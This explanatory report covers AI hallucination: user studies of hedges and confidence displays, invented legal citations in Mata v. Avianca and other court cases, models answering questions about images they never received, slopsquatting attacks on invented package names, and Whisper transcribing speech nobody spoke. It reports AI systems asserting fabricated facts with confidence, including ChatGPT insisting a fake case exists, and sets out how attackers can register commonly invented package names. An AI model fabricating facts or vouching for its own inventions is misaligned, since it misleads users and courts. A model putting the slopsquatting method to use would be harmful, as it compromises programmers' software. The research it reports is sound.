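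*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested 192 people with eight questions from the same medical collection, and half of the AI's answers were again wrong. Participants saw one of three displays instead of hedges: a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on words with low token probability.

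A hedge is little help if it makes people distrust right and wrong answers alike, so the table reports right and wrong AI answers separately. It gives the share of cases in which participants' final answer matched the AI's. The group without AI never saw the AI's answers, so its figures show how often people would have reached the same answer on their own.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Matched right AI answers | Matched wrong AI answers |
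|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No AI answer | 78% | 35% |
| 2024 | Plain answers | 89% | 67% |
| 2024 | First-person hedge on half the answers | 90% | 52% |
| 2024 | General hedge on half the answers | 89% | 60% |
| 2026 | Plain answers | 83% | 52% |
| 2026 | One score for the answer | 77% | 55% |
| 2026 | A score for each step | 82% | 52% |
| 2026 | Highlighted words | 89% | 57% |

First-person hedges worked as a warning should, reducing reliance on wrong answers by 15 percentage points without reducing reliance on right ones. General hedges had about half that effect. But people who saw first-person hedges still accepted far more wrong answers than the group without AI gave.

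This result is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The most likely explanation is that the hedges made people check the answers, since checking leads people to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

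Participants still did worse when the AI hedged a right answer. In the group with general hedges, their accuracy on questions the AI had got right was 95% without a hedge and 83% with one. On questions the AI had got wrong, it was 33% without a hedge and 48% with one. A model that hedged mainly when it was wrong would keep most of the gain on wrong answers and avoid much of the loss on right ones.

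The displays in the 2026 experiment did not reproduce this benefit. Highlighted words increased agreement with the AI by about six points, whether its answer was right or wrong. Participants who saw the single score appeared to agree less with right answers and more with wrong ones, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Scores for each step left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. Participants who saw them opened links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group with plain answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer's reliability and so felt less need for outside sources. In all four groups, 62% to 66% of final answers were right, with no significant differences.

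The poor quality of the scores was part of the problem. The researchers deliberately did not select them for quality because they wanted to test the kind of uncertainty estimates current models produce, which are often overconfident. The experiment therefore shows that a detailed display of poor estimates can discourage checking, but not how people would respond to good estimates.

### What "pretty sure" and "85%" mean to a reader

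A model also needs to choose words that readers understand as intended. *Relying on the Unreliable* used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. People relied on the answer 96% of the time after "I am certain it's" and 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure", 68% for "I'm fairly sure" and 84% for "most likely".

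Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. People relied on the answer 84% of the time after "I am sure" and 88% after "I'm sure". The gap between "I'm pretty confident", also at 84%, and "I'm pretty sure", which split people almost evenly, is harder to explain by chance. People relied on answers with "most likely" almost as often as those with "I'm sure", so it would be a weak warning on an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

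The chat models in that research most often expressed doubt by saying "I'm not sure." In the trivia task, readers treated the phrase almost like an abstention. In the medical experiment, people gave the same final answer as the AI in 73% of the cases where it began with "I'm not sure, but" or a similar phrase. There, a full explanation with links followed the hedge, and people could check the answer. The same hedge can lead readers to reject a bare guess but barely reduce their trust in a well-argued paragraph.

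People disagree about what confidence percentages measure, even though percentages look precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the reader didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

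The same researchers then showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot exchange about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Most also saw high or low confidence shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence next to the sources.

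On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The confidence signs were unrelated to whether an answer was right, yet they affected ratings as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. The effect of the signs did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. Percentages worked no better than labels, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. People were rating a screenshot, though, and someone about to take the drug might read the warning more carefully.

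### The preference for decisive answers

If people prefer decisive answers, the companies that sell chatbots have little commercial reason to make them express doubt. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this preference with 599 people in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each person rated 18 answers to general questions, some right and some invented. Four of the five groups also saw two or four refusals worded "I'm unable to answer that question."

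People were most satisfied with right answers, then invented ones, then refusals, although they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the right ones. On a five-point scale, right answers scored about 0.75 points higher than invented ones, and the two together averaged about 1.9 points higher than refusals. People rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did. Nahar and colleagues point out that training a model on ratings like these may teach it to guess. Researchers have found the same bias against doubt in reward models.

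Hedges can also make people less satisfied. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people playing a word game received advice from GPT. They were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that had hedges or assurances added. In the medical experiment, the first-person hedges that best protected readers also lowered their stated intention to rely on the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. With general hedges the score was 3.36, which was not significantly different from plain answers.

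Refusals may hurt a company less than these ratings suggest. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, refusals affected overall ratings of the system only among people who strongly disliked ambiguity. Average satisfaction was 3.21 when two of the 18 responses were refusals with a reason, compared with 3.38 when the system never refused. Those refusals replaced correct and invented answers equally often. A model that is good at telling correct answers from invented ones would mostly withhold the invented ones, which people liked less.

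In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 59% said the same for everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked answers.

A company might still fear losing users over confident errors. One interviewee said of a wrong answer marked as high confidence, "I would probably not use AI again." The large experiment gives only weak support for this fear. When people learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale, but the confidence sign made little difference. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence sign and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one, but trust in the high-confidence answers had also started slightly higher,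 so it had further to fall. Users seem to lose trust far more because of the error than because of the tone. They can also react only to errors they discover, and some lawyers discovered theirs when courts could not find the cases they had cited.

A better reply to the objection is that an answer can show doubt without being indecisive throughout. A biography can state most facts plainly and mark a single date as uncertain. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees suggested that the chatbot highlight the parts a reader should check.

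In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark anything they doubted in long answers about people, historical events and science. The readers marked single dates or terms, sentences, whole paragraphs and connections between two statements. Very specific details often made them suspicious. An invented dissertation title might have made them suspicious too, but they had been told to look for doubtful passages, which ordinary users rarely do.

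Mei and colleagues then built a tool that picks out doubtful passages, ranks them, explains why each is doubtful and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people checked long answers with limited resources, using both this tool and a simpler one that showed confidence cues. With the fuller tool, they checked more efficiently, made better choices about what to check and reported a lower workload. These results are encouraging, but the group was small, and because the comparison was with another kind of warning, the study doesn't show whether users would prefer marked answers to unmarked ones.

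The marks also have to be in the right places. Highlighting based on token probabilities often marks the wrong words, because a word can have a low probability just because the model could have phrased the same fact differently. A reader who sees the word in red will reasonably suspect the fact. This may be one reason why highlighting did not help people reject wrong answers in the 2026 medical experiment. Participants were divided on the highlighting, and some found it a useful guide to what needed checking.

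### Warnings on every answer

The simplest warning is a fixed notice telling users to check what the chatbot says. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a notice with two more elaborate warnings. In the study, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately bad, and answered again.

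One group saw the same reminder to verify the information under every piece of advice. A second group saw the advice with words of low token probability highlighted. A third got an argument that didn't state the answer, so participants had to work it out. A control group saw the plain advice.

On the logic questions, only the fixed reminder significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. With it, people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. Highlighting and leaving answers unstated both helped people resist bad advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice, though that drop could be chance. On the jars, none of the three improved the balance. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt good estimates in full, and leaving answers unstated reduced the use of both good and bad advice.

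None of the warnings significantly changed the accuracy of the final answers. Across all groups, 46% of the final answers to the logic questions were right. If participants had always chosen correctly between their own first answer and the model's, 62% would have been right.

Like the randomly placed hedges, the fixed reminder can make people think again, even though it doesn't identify which answer is wrong. That effect may not last. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. Their experiment could not detect it because each participant saw the reminder only four times in about ten minutes. The major chatbots already show permanent notices that they can make mistakes, but Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers anyway.

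Some indirect evidence suggests that interruptions work better when they are rare. Nahar and colleagues found that when two of 18 responses were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes an experiment with an AI agent that posted messages in a group chat for its user. People trusted the agent more when it asked for approval only of messages flagged as sensitive than when it asked before every message.

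These experiments may also make general warnings look more useful than they are in practice. In both medical experiments, half of the AI's answers were wrong, so a participant who checked them all would have found errors in half of them. If a chatbot is wrong once in twenty answers, someone who follows a warning on every answer will usually find nothing wrong and will probably stop checking.

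## Invented citations in court filings

When a lawyer puts a chatbot's answer in a court filing, the opposing side has a reason to look for errors, and the judge can order the lawyer to explain them. Court records therefore document confident hallucinations in detail. The record in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case, includes the prompts.

### From prompt to sanction in Mata v. Avianca

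Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the limit. Schwartz had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) used testimony and the chat history to reconstruct what happened next.

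Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the limit. The reply described the law in general terms, included a caveat that the answer depended on the country of the lawsuit, and then supported his position without citing any cases. The caveat was misleading because courts have generally held that the treaty is meant to set a uniform limit everywhere.

He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions, with names, courts and page references, but did not mark which decisions were invented. Looking up each citation on a free legal website would have exposed the invented ones.

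Schwartz did look up one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He couldn't find it, which was a warning that it might not exist, but he cited it anyway. He testified that he thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to access, and that it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made it up. Castel could not tell whether Schwartz searched before the first filing, on 1 March 2023, or before a later one.

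His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for style and opened none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of them. Castel also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to supply copies.

The lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and reading them would have been enough to show that they were fake. *Varghese* starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese, turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. Its page reference belongs to an unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

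Screenshots show that Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. A search of either would have shown that this was false. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of the exchange. His May affidavit suggested that the reply had misled him before he filed, but in June he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Whenever he asked, the reply came from the same model as the citation, so it was not independent evidence that the case existed.

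On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He based his finding of bad faith largely on how the lawyers had behaved after others questioned the cases, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

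### Real cases with invented quotations

Checking that a case exists can expose an invented one, but not a false quotation from a real one. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) writes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that hallucinations in court filings now often are false quotations from real cases. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, issued the ruling on 18 February 2026.

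The appeal was about a sanction against the lawyer Shawn Jaffer and his firm, whom a lower court had ordered to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' legal fees for suing without a proper investigation. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the firm, filed a reply brief in which the judges counted 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements.

Hersh's brief attributed four of the quotations to a single Supreme Court decision, *Fox v. Vice*, and misquoted the opposing side's brief in another. It also described *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanction that the court in that case had upheld, and it denied that the opponents had served a formal motion for sanctions, though one of them had.

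Nothing in the format of these passages would have warned a reader, since the cases exist and the quotations sound like something a judge would write. To catch a false quotation, Hersh would have had to open the decision and search for the words. Catching the mistake about *Lewis* required reading how the case ended, and catching the missing motion required checking the case file.

The judges had no chat history, only the brief and Hersh's explanations. Hersh first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges asked which ones, then went through the case summaries on the free sites she named and found none of the quotations. Hersh admitted using AI but said it was only to organise her arguments and split up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her and concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and that she had not checked it. They fined her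 $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lower if she had been more forthcoming.

### Why citations go unchecked

A legal citation is unusually easy to check because it gives the volume and page where the decision should be. To check a claim about Adam Kalai's birthday, a reader would first have to find a source. But a citation's precision also makes it look like the result of research, and in the experiments on reader trust, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors.

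The Free Law Project, a non-profit, runs a free lookup for single citations and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the lookup shows whether a case exists, but not whether it supports the lawyer's point or whether a later court has overturned it.

Software can do some of the harder checks. For *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a test from 1,300 excerpts of legal text, most from real briefs, with five kinds of planted errors. They gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web and counted how many errors it caught.

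| Error | What a checker needs | Share caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A citation lookup | 100% |
| The citation leads to a case with another name | A lookup and a comparison of names | 97.1% |
| The quotation is not in the case | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | A careful reading of the decision | 84.0% |
| The page reference is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

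The last figure is low because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. The figures don't include false alarms, where the checker flags a correct citation. On this evidence, an automated check would probably have caught every fake case in *Mata* but might have missed two or three of the 16 quotations in *Fletcher*.

GPT-5 also found more than ten typing errors in briefs that lawyers wrote before such models existed. One brief gave volume 216 for a case in volume 276. So a failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is invented, and Schwartz's excuses were not absurd in themselves. But a failed lookup is still a reason to find the decision before citing it.

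Models invent citations often enough that checking every one matters. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of free ChatGPT and found that GPT-5.1, since superseded, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. If those errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation. Paid specialist products also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering.

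A web search is not always an independent check either, because the search engine may put an AI answer above the results. For *Doppelgänger Hallucinations Test for Google Against the 22 Fake Citations*, the consultant Chad Ratashak searched for 22 fake cases from a Missouri lawsuit. In five of the searches, Google's AI summary treated the fake case as real. The test was small and informal, but an English case suggests that the problem also affects professionals.

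In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written decision referred three times to a case that does not exist, according to *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news site's account of the judgment. The site adds that The Guardian understands the case came from an AI answer during an internet search. The boy's lawyers discovered the error only in October, when the prosecution service disclosed the document. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory but found that the error had not affected the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the service had already put at least one other fictitious case before that court.

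Outside the law, even a deliberate check can miss invented quotations. Steven Rosenbaum's 2026 book contained some, although claims derived from AI had gone to a fact-checker. Quotations from interviews and speeches have no central register like the one for court decisions, so a checker has to find the original or ask the speaker. Failing to find the original is only weak evidence that the quotation was invented. A checker who receives only the claims marked as coming from AI also depends on the author to mark all of them.

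### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the main public list of court decisions about such errors. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total of 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The latest available country split is from 10 October, when the total was 2,184. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that 1,492 of those cases, or 68%, were in the United States. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is particularly strong there because court information is easier to get, so the split doesn't show that American lawyers make more of these errors.

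*AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if the court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He doesn't try to count all fake citations.

Published totals differ mainly because the list grows so quickly. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and more than 2,000 by October. Some reports also count only part of it. The *Fletcher* ruling cites 239 cases, counting only those involving lawyers in the United States as of February. Other trackers have different rules about what to count. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected ones.

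Vaquill analysed the American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In about four fifths of the lawyer entries, the database doesn't identify the AI tool, so it can't show which models cause the most problems. A professional sanction is recorded in 116 of the lawyer entries. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of them, with a median of $3,000, so the list is not a count of fines.

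The largest amount, about $110,000, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon and may include legal fees as well as penalties. The court found that someone had deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they were meant to support, and called this a cover-up. A false statement of law is also harder to check without its citation.

The number of new cases may be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but the fall could also reflect delays in finding recent decisions, or a shift towards less noticeable errors like those in *Fletcher*. Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts, "all things considered", whereas the *Fletcher* judges wrote in February that the problem was getting worse.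 The database isn't enough to settle this, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text or how many false citations go unchallenged.

### Who has to check

American courts hold the person who files responsible for checking the citations. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. The rule applies whatever tool the filer used, and it covers people who represent themselves.

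Some courts have considered rules specifically for AI. The Fifth Circuit drafted one that would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. The court dropped the proposal after public comment because it considered the existing rules sufficient. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Vaquill reports that in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and required their firm to file certifications for two years.

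A certificate may remind a careful lawyer to check the citations, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the filing in *Mata* was true, without having read any of the cases it cited.

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued an interim injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the injunction as holding Google directly liable. Google could face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

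German case law had protected search engines from direct liability for listing other people's content. The broadcaster DW reports that the court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews because they evaluate the results and restate them in new words. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that the publishers would have had no claim against the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false statements. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

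The trade magazine Security Management reported that Google planned to appeal. The ruling protects people whom a false answer describes. Even if it stands, it doesn't establish that a lawyer who relied on an invented case could make the provider pay. The injunction requires Google to stop repeating particular falsehoods, not to mark answers that may be wrong.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating reliability itself, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, and their providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could reduce accuracy. The high-risk category includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not a general chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a brief. Under the Act as passed in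 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as courts and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

An accuracy figure in the instructions is an average over a system's answers. A judge's clerk could learn from it that some quotations will be false, but not which ones. The Act's accuracy duties, Rule 11 and the Munich injunction do not require warnings on individual answers.

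## Errors passed from one system to the next without a warning

A lawyer can look up an invented case before citing it, but a program that receives an invented answer will usually use it without checking. OpenAI tests how readily its models supply such answers by asking them questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, with all the charts removed, so the correct reply is that there is no chart.

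*AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Anthropic's model Claude, reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 86.7% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, confirms this figure, rounded to 87%, and gives 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for this situation by removing important content from some requests, making tools fail in others, and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The test closely resembles that training, so the 9% may overstate how well the model notices other kinds of missing input.

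The improvement did not carry over to later models. The newest comparable scores come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December. GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the questions when the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% when the rules were looser. GPT-5.1 answered about 34% in both cases. (OpenAI describes the measure slightly differently in the two reports, so the 9% may not be directly comparable.)

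OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of abstaining. A model can't report a missing chart with an integer. But the format is only part of the reason, since GPT-5.1 answered about a third of the same strict prompts, and GPT-5.2 still answered more than half of the looser ones.

Overall figures would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-5.2 had improved on GPT-5.1 in general while getting much worse at noticing a missing image. In a large sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's monitors classed 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This category includes invented facts and overconfident answers.

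### Why the receiving program sees a success

When ordinary software tries to read a file that isn't there, the operating system returns an error. In most programming languages the program then stops, unless its author has written code to handle the error.

When a program asks a language model about a missing image and the model answers anyway, the program receives no error. The server reports success because it received a request and sent back text. If the program expects an integer and the reply is "42", the reply also passes any format check. Suppose a company's software uses a model to read sales charts and copies the figures into a spreadsheet. If one upload fails and the model replies "42", the software enters that number alongside the real figures with nothing to distinguish it from them.

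Hetzscholdt's essay lists several ways all or part of a document can be lost before it reaches the model. A scanned PDF may contain no readable text, software may cut off a long file at a length limit, or a link may lead to a login page. In each case the model can receive empty or partial input without an error flag.

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models from several companies on image questions in 20 categories, with the images removed. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing images without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions typical of automated testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

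The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any images, repeating the request 200 times for each kind. The model often found nothing wrong or gave no diagnosis, but overall it named a disease more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photo failed to upload could therefore be told they might have cancer.

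A company that monitors accuracy might not notice that its model had stopped receiving images. On six widely used tests, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without any images, because the wording of a question often reveals much of the answer. These answers also aren't poor enough to stand out. GPT-5.1 did better when it answered as if it had seen an image than when researchers told it there was none and asked it to guess.

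A program can detect a missing image simply by checking that the file exists before it sends the question. To catch a blank or unrelated image, it must check the content. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) used a separate network to measure how well a picture matched a text, and withheld the model's answer if the match was poor. Without this check, 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57% to 75% of cases, compared with 7.5% when it was used. The check correctly sorted 83.5% of images into related, unrelated and blank.

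The other option is to train the model to decline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that its method eliminated answers about blank images but also caused some refusals on valid ones. The remaining errors involved images of the expected type that were not the ones in question, such as a real scan swapped for another, which is also the mix-up a person would find hardest to spot.

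### Package names that attackers can register

Programmers often ask a model for code that uses packages, which are ready-made pieces of software from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Sometimes the model names a package that doesn't exist.

A study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025 tested 16 models from 2024 for invented package names. The models wrote 576,000 code samples in response to questions that came partly from language models and partly from the programming forum Stack Overflow. There were about 40,000 questions, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a later test of newer models, reports that in the 2025 study, on average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models were invented. The invented references included 205,474 different names.

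If nobody has registered a hallucinated package name, the installer warns the programmer that it can't find the package. But anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker does so and uploads malicious code, the code installs without that error. The attacker never has to contact the programmer or the company behind the model. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

The attack works only if the attacker can predict the name, so a name that one model invents once is of little use. *PackMonitor* describes how an attacker could ask popular models many questions, collect the invented names that come up most often and register them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* tested five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and found 104 names that all five invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker could find such a name with one model and use it against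 users of another. Repetition also weakens the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, because a model that gives the same invented name twice passes.

Measured rates of package hallucination can be too high because code may refer to a real package by a different name from the one in the registry. Programmers install `opencv-python`, for example, but write `import cv2`. Early versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* counted such import names as package names. Python's built-in modules cause a similar problem because they aren't in the registry either. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a test of eight models, failing to account for these modules would have raised the apparent rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%.

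That test compared several defences that require no retraining. Retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Always choosing the most likely next token cut it to 19.3%. DoLa, a method that compares the network's layers to make its output more factual, raised it to 32.3%. These rates are averages across eight models, some of them very small, so they are too high for the leading commercial models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, invented nearly half of the packages it named.

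*PackMonitor* proposes restricting the model, as it writes, to package names from an approved list. This can prevent invented names entirely, but if the list is a current copy of the registry, it will include an attacker's package as soon as the attacker registers it. Court citations are safer in this respect because nobody can add a fake decision to the official reports. A company needs evidence that a package is trustworthy, for example from a list that its own staff have reviewed.

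### Speech that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers, which turn audio into text, can also invent text. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank through Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open recogniser. AphasiaBank is a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the Whisper transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. These inventions were harmful in 38% of cases, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. They were more common in transcripts of speakers who paused longer.

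The 1% comes from research recordings, so it isn't an error rate for medical transcription. But long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, which makes people with the condition more likely than others to have a false record of what they said.

Later evaluations focus on audio without speech, where any text in the transcript is invented. Recognisers are usually scored against transcripts of real speech, so a system can score well and still produce sentences during silence. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), by Barański and colleagues, was an early study of this kind. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), by Aparin, Popov and colleagues, adjusted Whisper's internal activity to suppress invented text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) trained a recogniser to respond to uncertainty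 in the signal and compared it with other recent systems.

| Test | Recogniser | Clips without speech that produced text |
|---|---|---|
| Barański, 2025 | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% |
| Aparin, 2026 | Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% |
| Aparin, 2026 | Whisper large-v3 with adjusted activity | 27.3% |
| Whisper-Aware LLM, 2026 | Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% |
| Whisper-Aware LLM, 2026 | Seed-ASR | 25.2% |
| Whisper-Aware LLM, 2026 | Funasr-ASR | 29.3% |
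| Whisper-Aware LLM, 2026 | The new recogniser | 4.5% |

The same version of Whisper invented text for 40% of the clips in one test and 87% in another, so results depend heavily on the choice of clips, and we can't compare systems across tests. Within each test, though, the remedies made a large difference. The remedy used by Aparin and colleagues also slightly increased errors on real speech.

Many of Whisper's hallucinations are stock phrases. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) lists repeated acknowledgements, phrases typical of subtitles, and markers for applause. Barański and colleagues therefore compiled the most common ones so that software could remove them. A filter like this won't catch an unusual hallucinated sentence, and it may delete a stock phrase that someone actually said.

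Invented text can also spread from one recogniser to another. Developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on transcripts Whisper had produced. If such a transcript contains an invented sentence and nobody removes it, the new system learns that sentence as the correct transcription of the audio.

In a clinic, the recording is the one independent check on a transcript. If a sentence about a drug looks odd, a doctor can play back that moment and hear whether the patient said it or was silent. If the software has deleted the audio, perhaps for privacy, the doctor has only memory, and a colleague who reads the notes a year later has neither. A second program that summarises the transcript for the patient's file may also remove the odd wording that would have made someone suspicious. Keeping the audio until a person has approved the notes would at least let that person check them against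 it.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Many AI products now work in steps. An agent, a language model that acts through software tools, may search for documents, extract figures, write code and run it, with each step using the result of the one before. Suppose a task has ten steps, each is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$$

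So about 40% of runs contain at least one error, although each step looks reliable on its own.

Now suppose the system flags half of the errors and someone corrects them. The chance that a step ends up right rises to 97.5%, and

$$0.975^{10} \approx 0.776$$

A warning that misses half of all errors still reduces the share of failed runs from 40% to 22%.

Warnings also have false alarms. If the system flags 5% of the correct steps as well, the expected number of flags in a run is

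$$10 \times (0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.5) = 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725$$

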